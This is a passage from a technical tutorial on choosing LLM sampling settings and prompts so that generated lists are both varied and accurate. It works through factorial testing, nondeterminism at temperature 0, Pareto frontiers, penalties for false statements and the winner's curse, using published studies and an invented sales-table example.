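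The order of the examples may matter too. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists known biases, including favouring the answers that appear last in the prompt (recency bias) or most often among the examples (majority-label bias). A prompt that ends with a store comparison may therefore lead the model to produce more store comparisons. Shuffling the examples on each call should spread the recency effect across them. Hou and Tang shuffled parts of the problem in the prompt, rather than examples, in tests on one set of logic puzzles. This increased the variety of valid answers by 27 to 34 percentage points more than raising the temperature with min-p did.

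### Checking for copied examples

Copying can be hard to notice because a copy of a good example looks like a good output. When Zhu and colleagues had a base model write programming questions, it repeated phrases from the examples in its prompt, so the questions looked more realistic but were less varied. *Contrast Matters* (2026) describes a more obvious case, in which a translation model trained with similar examples reproduced a translation from its prompt instead of translating the new sentence.

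In the one-shot prompt for the sales job, Company C sells 20, 35 and 30 units, and Company D sells 25, 15 and 40. Ranked by sales, Company C's stores are in the same order as Company A's, and Company D's are in the same order as Company B's. If the model copied "Company D sells most in Store 3" and changed only the name to Company B, the statement would be true, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the copying.

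A different example table solves this. Suppose Company C sells 42, 20 and 30 units, and Company D sells 25, 35 and 15. Each of the fifteen comparisons between two figures has the opposite result from the matching comparison in the sales table. "Company C sells most in Store 1" is true of the new example but becomes false when copied as "Company A sells most in Store 1", so the copy will fail the check for truth. Yang and colleagues' test with made-up words worked the same way, because copying and following the definitions led to different answers.

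Comparing the output with the examples can also reveal copied sentence patterns. A script can change C to A and D to B in each example, ignore the store numbers and figures, and count how many outputs have the same form. Some will match by chance, so the script also has to count matches for a prompt without examples. If 40% of the statements match with examples and 25% match without them, the examples account for about 15 percentage points. The first fix to try is replacing the example that the most outputs match. If the share of matches stays high and the prompt yields no more distinct correct statements than it does without examples, a written description of the format is the better choice.

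## Testing the settings together

Testing one setting at a time, with everything else fixed, shows what that setting does in one situation. The result may not hold once another setting changes. Suppose these are the average distinct correct counts for lists of thirty statements about the sales table:

| | T = 0.3 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 18 | 21 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 23 | 17 |

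Step-by-step prompting increases the number of statements by five at the lower temperature and reduces it by four at the higher one. This could be because reasoning makes the text longer, so there are more chances for a high temperature to cause a mistake that carries into later statements.

Someone who starts with the direct prompt at 0.3 finds that a higher temperature adds three statements and that step-by-step prompting adds five. If these effects added up, both changes together would give 26 statements, but they give 17, which is fewer than the original 18. Someone who starts with the direct prompt at 1.0 finds that lowering the temperature or switching to step-by-step prompting makes the list worse, so they stay at 21 and never try step-by-step prompting at 0.3, which gives 23.

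A factorial design avoids both mistakes by testing every combination of the chosen values. Each combination is a cell. The main effect of a setting is the average change it causes across the values of the other settings. Two settings interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the example:

`main effect of step-by-step prompting = (5 + (−4)) / 2 = 0.5`

`interaction = (−4) − 5 = −9`

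The main effect of the higher temperature is −1.5. Judging by the main effects alone, neither setting seems to matter much, but the best combination of settings beats the worst by six statements.

A factorial design also estimates main effects more precisely from the same number of outputs. With 60 lists, one-at-a-time testing puts 20 in each of three cells and estimates each effect from 40 lists. A two-by-two grid puts 15 in each of four cells and uses all 60 to estimate each main effect, which makes the variance of each estimate a third smaller. The interaction above has twice the standard error of a main effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many lists.

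### The chart study as a worked case

Wang and colleagues began their chart study with a search for settings that made lists both varied and accurate. They tested these values:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4, GPT-4V (which also reads images), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Temperature | 0, 0.7 |
| Chart format | Vega-Lite, Matplotlib or ggplot2 code; a scene graph (a structured description of the chart's visual elements); an image; an image plus any one of the four text formats |
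| Prompt | Direct, or guided through three requests |
| Example | None, or one chart with about 150 human statements |

With each configuration, the model described two bar charts, both with two groups of three figures, like the sales table. Testing every combination would have taken 576 trials, but only GPT-4V could read images, so the researchers ran 272. Each trial produced thirty statements, 8,160 in all. The prompts asked the model to predict what people would write about the chart and to make the thirty statements different in meaning. Without an example, neither prompt told the model that the statements had to be true.

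The researchers scored the lists in four steps:

1. GPT-4 grouped the statements in each list by meaning, and the number of groups was the distinct count.
2. To check GPT-4's grouping, the researchers grouped the lists from ten configurations by hand, choosing configurations from the 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile of the distinct count.
3. They kept the most varied quarter of configurations, ranked separately with and without an example. This left 18 with an example and 19 without.
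4. Two coders sorted the statements from these 37 configurations into accurate, ambiguous and inaccurate. The configuration with the most accurate statements won, and fewer inaccurate statements broke a tie.

The cut in step 3 reduced the manual coding from 8,160 statements to 2,220.

In the check, r² was 0.83, so a straight-line fit to GPT-4's counts explained 83% of the variation in the manual counts. With only ten configurations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.96. A high r² also shows that the two counts rise together, but not that they are equal. If GPT-4 had always found twice as many groups as a person, r² would still have been 1. The check therefore supports using GPT-4 to tell very varied lists from repetitive ones, but not to distinguish between configurations close to the cutoff.

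These were the five most accurate configurations without an example, with the average number of statements out of 30:

| Model | Temperature | Chart format | Prompt | Accurate | Ambiguous | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | ggplot2 | Guided | 23 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4V | 0.7 | Vega-Lite and image | Direct | 21.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4V | 0.7 | Matplotlib | Direct | 21 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
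| GPT-4V | 0 | Scene graph and image | Guided | 20.5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | ggplot2 | Direct | 20 | 2 | 8 |

With an example, the top five were:

| Model | Temperature | Chart format | Prompt | Accurate | Ambiguous | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.7 | Vega-Lite and image | Direct | 24 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | Vega-Lite | Guided | 24 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4V | 0 | Scene graph and image | Guided | 23.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
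| GPT-4 | 0 | Matplotlib | Direct | 22.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | Scene graph | Direct | 22 | 2 | 6 |

The ten winning configurations vary in temperature, prompt and chart format, but all use GPT-4 or GPT-4V. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the most varied lists, but most of its configurations had an accuracy below one third, and most of its statements were ambiguous. GPT-3.5 often wrote more false statements than true ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model mattered most. Newer models have replaced all four, so the ranking no longer helps anyone choose a model. The procedure is still useful because a program can measure variety across a large grid of settings, so people can save their effort for judging accuracy.

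Measuring how much each setting matters requires results from the losing configurations as well as the winners. Among the winners alone, a setting with no effect would appear at both values, but so would a setting whose effect reverses from one model to another. Only one pair of configurations in the two tables differs by prompt alone. With GPT-4 at temperature 0 and ggplot2 code, the guided prompt gave 23 accurate statements and 2 inaccurate ones, while the direct prompt gave 20 and 8. No pair differs by temperature alone, so the effect of temperature can't be measured directly from the tables.

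### What the chart study could have missed

Configurations were filtered by variety before their statements were checked for accuracy, so false statements counted toward variety. For prompts without an example, the cutoff was an average above 21 groups. A configuration with 29 true statements in 20 groups would have been eliminated, while one with 22 groups, half of them false, would have passed. Nobody coded the accuracy of the three quarters of configurations that were eliminated, so the most accurate one may have been among them.

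The final ranking also did not account for repetition among the accurate statements. The winner without an example had 23 accurate statements and 7 others, in more than 21 groups. If each of the 7 others formed its own group, the accurate statements may have covered as few as 15 facts or as many as 23. For the configuration in fifth place, the range is about 11 to 20. Because the ranges overlap, ranking by the number of distinct correct facts could give a different order.

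Each configuration produced only one list per chart. If the sixty statements behind each average were independent, the gap of three statements between first and fifth place would have a standard error of about 2.5. The real error is probably larger, because one misread bar can make several statements in a list false. When the researchers reused the two winning configurations in their second experiment, accuracy on the same bar layout fell from 77% to 68% without an example and from 80% to 70% with one. They had changed the prompt's wording slightly, but one would also expect a drop after picking the highest of many noisy scores.

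Two charts are also too few to represent bar charts in general. In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues combined each of two topics, such as drink prices and the popularity of bands, with each of two sets of figures, keeping the temperature at 0. They measured what share of GPT-4's statements would have to switch to another type of comparison to make two lists of statements match. For bars placed side by side, this share was 33% when the topic changed and 22% when the figures changed. The topic mattered more than the figures in three of the four layouts. A configuration that does well on a chart about computer sales may therefore produce quite different statements about another subject.

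### A code-generation study with missing cells

Blyth, Wagner and Treude (2024), in *Creative and Correct*, searched for settings that make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write code that is both varied and correct. They requested ten solutions to each of the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval. They started with GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, with all ten solutions in one response. They then tried 20 variations, most of which changed one setting, such as the model, temperature, top-p, prompt or penalty on repeated tokens.

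They measured correctness with pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k solutions passes all the tests. If c of n solutions pass, then

`pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)`

where C again counts combinations. For k = 1, which they used, this is simply c/n. To measure variety, a program looked for pairs of solutions that were near-copies of each other.

Raising the temperature consistently increased variety and reduced correctness. Two other settings produced the most extreme trade-offs. With a strong frequency penalty, which makes a token less likely the more often it has appeared, only 4% of pairs were near-copies, but only 11% of solutions were correct. The penalty probably reduced correctness because code has to repeat names and brackets. Requesting three solutions at a time, while discouraging tokens from earlier solutions, resulted in 69% of solutions being correct and 20%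 of pairs being near-copies.

Blyth and colleagues then combined features of the best trade-offs. They used GPT-4, requested three solutions at a time, discouraged earlier tokens and added either a mild or a strong frequency penalty. The version with the strong penalty had the highest correctness in the study, at 69%. When tested on its own, that penalty had lowered correctness so much that anyone who needed correct code would have rejected it. The result suggests a large interaction, but the model and the prompting method changed together. The study didn't test GPT-4 with the strong penalty alone, so we can't tell which change prevented the loss of correctness.

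The variety scores also included failed programs, so most of the variety under the strong penalty with GPT-3.5 was among wrong answers. *HeuriGym* never tested zero demonstrations with one round of feedback, so its results can't show how much the two settings interact.

### Do the settings interact in newer studies?

Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, report a crossover much like the invented one. They gave Grok-4.1 39 olympiad-level mathematics problems with two prompts, four temperatures, and reasoning mode on or off. Each of the 16 cells had one response per problem. With reasoning on, the numbers of correct answers were:

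| Prompt | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 21 | 23 | 23 | 20 |
| Step-by-step | 21 | 21 | 20 | 23 |

Salah and Muneer conclude that users should tune temperature and prompt together. That is sensible advice, but the crossover is weak evidence for it. The direct prompt is three problems ahead at a temperature of 0.7 and three behind at 1.0. This interaction of six problems, or 15 percentage points, has a standard error of up to 16 points, so chance alone could produce it.

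They also found that reasoning mode multiplied accuracy by 6.0 at temperature 0 and by 14.3 at temperature 1.0. The ratio rose mostly because so few answers were correct without reasoning. Out of 78 answers across both prompts, that number fell from 7 to 3, while the number correct with reasoning rose from 42 to 43. The difference between the two grew only from 35 answers to 40. An interaction can look large as a ratio and small as a difference, so it is best to choose the scale before seeing the results.

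There is better evidence that the effect of temperature depends on the model. La Rosa's tests showed this clearly for accuracy, and the same is true for variety. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), a study of word associations, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave nearly the same responses each time even at a temperature of 2. D K and Hatzel varied the sampling settings when generating stories and found that temperature had a notable effect on only one model, an OLMo checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning. Top-p had no discernible effect on any model they tested.

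The effect of a prompt can depend on the model for one measure and not for another. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a standard prompt with one meant to increase diversity. On one of its test sets, the results were:

| Model | Distinct count | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.97 → 3.28 | 4.33 → 3.80 |
| Gemma2-9B | 2.27 → 3.54 | 4.13 → 3.37 |

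The distinct count rose by about 1.3 in both models, but quality fell by 0.53 in Llama and 0.76 in Gemma, so measuring only variety would have shown no interaction.

Some effects go in the same direction at different temperatures. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared two ways of organising a group of AI agents at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and groups with a leader produced less varied ideas at all three. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), higher temperatures increased variety, as did each of four longer prompts, though the paper measured variety only by wording and word frequencies.

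### Dividing the variation among model, prompt and chance

A large enough grid can show how much of the variation comes from each source. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, had 12 models list uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and collected 100 responses from each model to each prompt. Their statistical model splits every score into five parts:

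`score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + sampling noise`

The interaction for one model and prompt is the difference between their actual average and the average expected from their separate effects. The researchers counted the ideas and scored their originality.

| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
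| Interaction | 12% | 11% |
| Sampling noise | 11% | 34% |

Grok 4.1's ranking for originality depended on the prompt. It ranked first when the prompt addressed it as the most creative person on the planet, but as low as eleventh with other prompts. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with all ten prompts. Neither the step-by-step prompt nor the prompt with one example clearly improved originality over the direct prompt.

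These percentages apply to the models and prompts that Haase and colleagues chose. Without the prompts that pushed for unusual ideas, the prompt's share of originality would have been smaller. Every model ran at its provider's default settings, so differences in temperature count as part of the model's share. The researchers did not measure factual accuracy, and a list of original ideas can still lack variety.

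Sampling noise caused eight times as much variance in the number of ideas as the prompt did, so one response per combination of settings would show almost nothing about the prompt's effect. Averaging n responses divides the noise variance by n, so ten responses would bring it below the prompt's. By the same rule, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) concludes that a test with more repeats can use a higher temperature and stay equally reliable. Repeats make the average more certain without making any single output more accurate.

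Test inputs are another large source of variation. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) analysed diversity in three model families, with 100 inputs for each task and model. Diversity varied more between inputs than between families, though three families are too few to estimate the variation between families well.

### Randomness at temperature 0

Tests at temperature 0 still need repeated runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial interfaces can return different text for the same request at that setting. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab ran one request 1,000 times on a large open-weight model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 texts matched after the lab changed the software so that other requests in the same batch could not affect the result.

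The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and that the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. This usually has no visible effect, but it can change the output when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and the texts diverged from there.

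Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware setups, combining two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. The accuracy of one small reasoning model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. On a larger set of mathematics problems, it was only 1 point even at the lower precision. Small differences have more time to grow during long reasoning, and a few changed answers have a large effect on the score of a short test.

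Rounding affects sampled text too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has the largest effect on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. A seed, a number that fixes the random draws, therefore does not guarantee identical text.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) can also make a comparison less precise, a warning *GYROval* takes from earlier work by Miller. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. With many repeats at temperature 1, each question's score approaches that chance, and the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, each score is either 0 or 1, and the variance rises to 1/4. An average over the same number of questions is then less certain. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars when the budget allows.

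### Designing a joint test

For the sales job, the following procedure measures the settings and their interactions together.

1. **Choose the cells.** Two models, three temperatures, two prompts, and an example or none make 24 cells. Two temperatures cannot reveal a curve. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), the similarity between GPT-4o's product ideas was 0.38 at temperature 0, 0.37 at 0.5 and 0.32 at 1.0, so nearly all of the change came in the upper half. A model whose temperature users cannot change needs its own smaller grid.
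2. **Choose the items.** An item is one input, here one table of figures. If the configuration will only ever describe the sales table, that table is the only item needed. If it will describe many tables, test it on at least ten, with different topics as well as different figures.
3. **Repeat every cell on every item.** Three lists per table is a reasonable start. Rewording each prompt once or twice also helps to show whether a difference comes from the type of prompt or from an accident of wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measured these separately, with ten repeats of one prompt and 30 variants of it.
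4. **Keep everything else the same.** The rules for the temperature sweep apply here too. Also record the model version and date, and run the cells in random order, so that a change on the provider's side does not affect only one of them.
5. **Score equal numbers of outputs.** Request thirty statements in every cell, and find the distinct correct count of each list.
6. **Compare cells on the same items.** Subtract one cell's score from the other's for each table, then average the differences. This removes the variation that comes from some tables being easier than others.
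7. **Estimate the uncertainty by resampling items.** Draw ten tables at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and keep all the lists for each table together. Recalculate the difference, repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The same method works for an interaction.
8. **Test the leading cells again on new items.** If all 24 cells were equally good and each average had a standard error of one statement, the best would still look about two statements better than the mean.

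La Rosa used the resampling method in step 7 because treating the three responses to each question as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were. To allow for many comparisons, La Rosa also recorded the largest gain in each resample and used the 95th percentile of those gains as an upper limit. A user with only one table has to resample the lists instead, and the result applies only to that table.

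More items usually help more than more repeats. Suppose lists from one configuration vary with a standard deviation of 3, and the real difference between two configurations varies from table to table with a standard deviation of 2. With k tables and r lists per table, the standard error of the average difference is

`√(2² / k + 2 × 3² / (k × r))`

For thirty lists per configuration, this gives:

| Tables | Lists per table | Standard error |
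|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.9 |

Repeats reduce only the second term, so thirty lists about one table still say little about other tables.

The full grid of 24 cells, ten tables and three repeats produces 720 lists, or 21,600 statements. At the prices in the earlier example, the output would cost about $13. Checking it by hand at ten seconds per statement would take 60 hours, so a grid this size is practical only if a script does most of the checking. Otherwise, a smaller screening round can narrow the choice. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) screened four prompts and six temperatures for each model on about 100 problems. No prompt was best for every model. Differences of a few percentage points were within the noise, so a screening round of that size cannot rank the good configurations, but it can rule out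 one that fails badly, such as one 8-billion-parameter model above temperature 1.1.

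## Picking a configuration when variety and accuracy disagree

A joint test often ends with one configuration that writes the most varied lists and another that writes the most accurate ones. Suppose five configurations, K1 to K5, each wrote ten lists of thirty statements about the sales table, with these averages per list:

| Configuration | Distinct | Correct | Distinct correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
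| K1 | 12 | 29 | 11 | 1 |
| K2 | 18 | 27 | 16 | 3 |
| K3 | 22 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| K4 | 26 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| K5 | 17 | 24 | 14 | 6 |

"Distinct" counts all the different meanings in a list, including false ones, while "distinct correct" counts only the true ones.

### Finding the frontier

K2 is more varied than K5 (18 against 17) and more accurate (27 against 24), so there is no reason to choose K5 over K2 on these two measures. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. No configuration dominates K1, K2, K3 or K4, so these four form the frontier, also called the Pareto front.

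Each step along the frontier toward more variety reduces accuracy, and more true statements are lost for each meaning gained than in the step before. Going from K1 to K2 adds six meanings and loses two true statements. Going from K2 to K3 adds four and loses four, and going from K3 to K4 adds four and loses seven.

K4 is on the frontier only because false statements count as variety. Of its 26 meanings, 12 are false. Comparing configurations by distinct correct count and number of false statements removes K4, because K2 and K3 both produce more distinct facts with fewer errors. Only K1, K2 and K3 remain. Adding another measure can also bring a configuration back. For example, K5 would return if cost were included and K5 were the cheapest.

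Two diversity measures that nearly agree can still produce different frontiers. Blyth and colleagues searched 20 configurations for writing code and found four on the frontier when they measured variety by embeddings, but three when they used a program that detects near-copies. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.993. GPT-3.5 with its default settings was on neither frontier, because the method that requested three solutions at a time gave more variety and more correct code.

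### Rules for choosing one configuration

Several common rules pick different winners from the same table.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 90%, then the most varied | K2 |
| The two most varied, then the most accurate | K3 |
| Highest sum of distinct and correct | K2 and K3 tie |
| Highest sum after rescaling both measures | K2 |
| Highest distinct correct count | K3 |

An accuracy floor suits a job with a limit on errors, such as a list of thirty statements in which the client accepts at most three false ones. K1 and K2 meet a floor of 90%, and the rule picks K2 because it is more varied. The rule gives no credit for accuracy above the floor, and a single statement can decide the result. If K2 had 26 true statements instead of 27, the rule would pick K1, which states only 11 different facts. The rule picks K2 at any floor from 77% to 90% and K3 at any from 54% to 76%,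 so it is best to set the floor before seeing the results.

Starting with variety saves work when a program can count the meanings but a person has to check accuracy. Keeping the two most varied configurations, K3 and K4, means choosing K3, which is the more accurate of the two. Keeping only one gives K4, keeping three or four gives K2, and keeping all five gives K1.

The larger risk is that nobody checks the accuracy of K1 and K2, the two most accurate configurations. Wang and colleagues took this risk in their chart study by checking accuracy for only the most varied quarter of configurations.

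A small accuracy check before the filter would reduce the risk. The chart study had 136 configurations, so testing ten statements from each would have meant checking 1,360, fewer than the 2,220 statements the researchers coded. If a configuration needed at least seven true statements out of ten to stay in, one that is 80% accurate would pass 88% of the time, and one that is a third accurate would pass 2% of the time.

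### Weighted sums

A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between variety and accuracy:

`score = correct + w × distinct`

With w = 1, K2 and K3 both score 45, ahead of K4 with 42 and K1 and K5 with 41. K1 has the highest score when w is below 1/3, K2 when it is between 1/3 and 1, K3 when it is between 1 and 1.75, and K4 when it is above 1.75. With equal weights, a new false statement counts as much as a repeated true one, because the false statement adds one to the distinct count and the repeat adds one to the correct count.

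Rescaling each measure so that its lowest observed value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 breaks the tie. K2 then scores 6/14 + 11/13 = 1.27, and K3 scores 10/14 + 7/13 = 1.25. But these scores depend on which other configurations were in the test. Removing K1 changes both ranges, and K3 then beats K2 by 1.19 to 1.11, even though K1 should not affect the choice between them. Using a fixed range of 0 to 30 for both measures avoids this problem but, in this case, restores the tie.

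A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. Suppose a sixth configuration had 20 meanings and 24 true statements. No other configuration would dominate it, but at every weight either K2 or K3 would score higher. It would be chosen under an accuracy floor of 80%.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use a similar sum to describe the trade-off itself:

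`A + α × C = κ`

Here A is accuracy, C is creativity, α is the weight given to creativity, and κ is a constant representing the model's capacity. They suggest a low α for medical or legal work and a high α for fiction or brainstorming, and conclude that no single configuration suits every task.

The conclusion is sensible, but the researchers assume the total is constant without measuring it. If it were constant, no configuration of a model could beat another on both measures. But Blyth and colleagues found that one way of prompting GPT-3.5 beat the default on both.

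### Counting distinct correct outputs

The distinct correct count directly measures what the sales job asks for, so it needs no weight. K3 has the highest, at 17. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call this quantity yield and recommend it for synthetic data, ideas and creative writing. They generated 100 outputs for each of 22 tasks in which a program could check validity, and reported yield along with the two numbers that produce it:

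`yield = valid outputs × share of valid outputs that are unique`

| Configuration | Correct | Unique share of correct | Distinct correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 29 | 38% | 11 |
| K2 | 27 | 59% | 16 |
| K3 | 23 | 74% | 17 |
| K4 | 16 | 88% | 14 |

The breakdown shows that repetition holds K1 back, while K4 rarely repeats a true statement but makes many errors. Sorensen and colleagues removed only outputs with identical text. Doing the same for the sales job would count every paraphrase as a new fact.

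The count has one serious gap because false statements do not lower it. K3 has one more distinct correct statement than K2 but also four more false ones.

### Putting a price on false statements

To account for errors, subtract a cost for each false statement:

`net value = distinct correct − c × false`

Here c is the number of new true statements needed to offset the harm done by one false statement.

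| c | K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 | K5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 10.75 | 15.25 | 15.25 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | −0.5 | −21 | −1 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | −11 | −42 | −10 |

K3 is best when c is below 0.25, K2 when it is between 0.25 and 2.5, and K1 when it is above 2.5. K4 is never best. When c is hard to estimate, K2 is a reasonable default because it is best over a tenfold range.

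One way to estimate c is to ask how likely a new statement would have to be true before you would include it without checking. If the answer is t, then

`c = t / (1 − t)`

At that probability, the expected gain from including the statement equals the expected harm. A threshold of 50% means c = 1, 80% means c = 4, and 90% means c = 9. Someone who would include a statement only if it were at least 80% likely to be true should therefore choose K1.

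*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating such thresholds in the instructions for tests of language models, so that guessing no longer improves a model's score. According to the paper, the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which differs by problem, application and group of users. This variation is an obstacle for a general benchmark, but not for someone choosing a configuration for one job.

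If a person reviews the list, c is lower. Suppose it takes four minutes to find a new fact by hand and 30 seconds to reject a false statement. If the reviewer catches every false statement, c is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125, and K3 is best. But if the reviewer misses one false statement in ten, and each one that reaches readers counts as a loss of four facts, then c is 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.51, and K2 is best. K2 becomes better than K3 once the reviewer misses about 3% of false statements.

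### How the penalty changes published rankings

The chart study used inaccurate statements only to break ties, and subtracting points for them changes its ranking. With two points off for each inaccurate statement, the five best configurations without an example score 19, 16.5, 16, 17.5 and 4, in their original order. The fourth moves up to second place because it averaged only 1.5 inaccurate statements, and it would take first place if the penalty were above five points.

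That configuration also had the most ambiguous statements of the five, averaging 8. Taking off another half point for each one brings it level with the configuration originally in second place, so the penalty for ambiguous statements also affects the ranking.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, compared three commercial systems that answer questions from a supplied set of documents, including one from their own company, CustomGPT.ai. They gave one point for a correct answer, took off four for a wrong one, and gave zero when a system declined to answer.

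| System | Correct | Declined | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 |

Gemini gave the most correct answers, but OpenAI's system scored higher because it gave fewer wrong ones. Part of its lead came from an extra rule that counted any answer as wrong, even a correct one, on the 18 of 1,000 questions whose answers were not in the documents. Without that rule, OpenAI would score about 0.87 and Gemini about 0.85, a gap about a third as large. Even with the rule, the gap narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons.

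### Comparing methods over a range of temperatures

Some studies compare whole methods, such as two truncation samplers, instead of single configurations. Varying the temperature gives each method a curve of accuracy against diversity. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin and colleagues summarised each curve by the area under it, measuring diversity only among correct answers. On GSM8K, the area was 0.32 for top-p, 0.38 for min-p and 0.42 for their own method, which decodes greedily wherever a classifier predicts that a random draw would cause an error.

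The area helps to compare methods, but it does not say which temperature to use. The method with the larger area can also be worse at the accuracy a job needs, as in this invented example:

| | Diversity at 50% accuracy | At 80% | At 95% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Method Y | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Method Y is the better choice for someone who needs 95% accuracy, even though its area is smaller. The area calculation also adds a point with zero accuracy and zero diversity to every curve, as Troshin and colleagues do. For Method X, 43% of the area lies between that assumed point and the lowest accuracy tested, a range with no results.

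Choosing a method is easier when one is more accurate than the others at every relevant level of diversity. *p-less Sampling* (2025) reports this result for its new truncation sampler, tested with Llama-2-7B on QASC, a set of science questions. The comparison covered only settings with an average accuracy above 50%, and users of the sampler still have to choose a temperature.

### Why the best score is probably too high

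Every test score includes some luck. Picking the configuration with the highest score favours those that were lucky, so the winner will probably score lower next time, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

A small calculation shows the size of the effect. The five distinct correct counts have a mean of 14.4 and a variance of 5.3. If single lists vary with a standard deviation of 3, chance adds a variance of 9/10 = 0.9 to an average of ten lists, which is 17% of the total. According to a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the winner's lead over the mean is too large by that same share, on average:

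`expected overstatement = share of variance due to chance × (winner's score − mean score)`

For K3, the overstatement is 0.17 × 2.6, or about 0.4, so its real average is probably about 16.6. With only three lists per configuration, chance would account for 57% of the same variance, so the overstatement would be 1.5 and the best estimate for K3 would be 15.5. These figures are rough because five configurations are too few to estimate the variance well.

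The same paper shows why it is risky to keep every change that seems to help. Suppose a new prompt actually loses one statement per list, and the measured difference has a standard error of one statement. The prompt will still look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, it will seem to gain about half a statement on average, which is about 1.5 statements above its true effect.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the overstatement on 14 public benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks from each benchmark, allowing repeats, and ranked the models on it. They compared the top model's score on that set with its score on the full benchmark. The correction is the average difference, scaled down because the full benchmark has more tasks. It ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and the two largest corrections were for benchmarks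 with only 50 tasks.

To test the method, a winner was picked on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored on the other half. Its scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced that gap to 0.73. By the paper's calculation, halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks.

### Confirming the choice and handling ties

The last step of the joint test, running the two or three leading configurations again on new tables, is simpler than a statistical correction. The reported scores should come only from this second run. Choosing again based on these scores brings back a little of the problem. If K2 and K3 were equally good, the higher of their two new ten-list averages would be about half a statement too high.

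The leading configurations will often score too close together to tell which is best. K3 leads K2 by one distinct correct statement, with a standard error of 1.3. If the two were equally good, K3 would lead by at least that much in nearly a quarter of tests. Reducing the margin of error to one statement would take about 70 lists from each configuration.

Public leaderboards have the same problem. Xu and colleagues examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, and placed 13 of its 173 entries in a leading group that they could not rank from the data. They estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

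Two configurations this close can reasonably be treated as tied and compared on another measure. K2 averages four fewer false statements per list than K3. If errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.9, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. K2 is the better choice unless false statements matter very little. If the false counts were close too, the choice could depend on price or speed.

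### Choosing for a particular use

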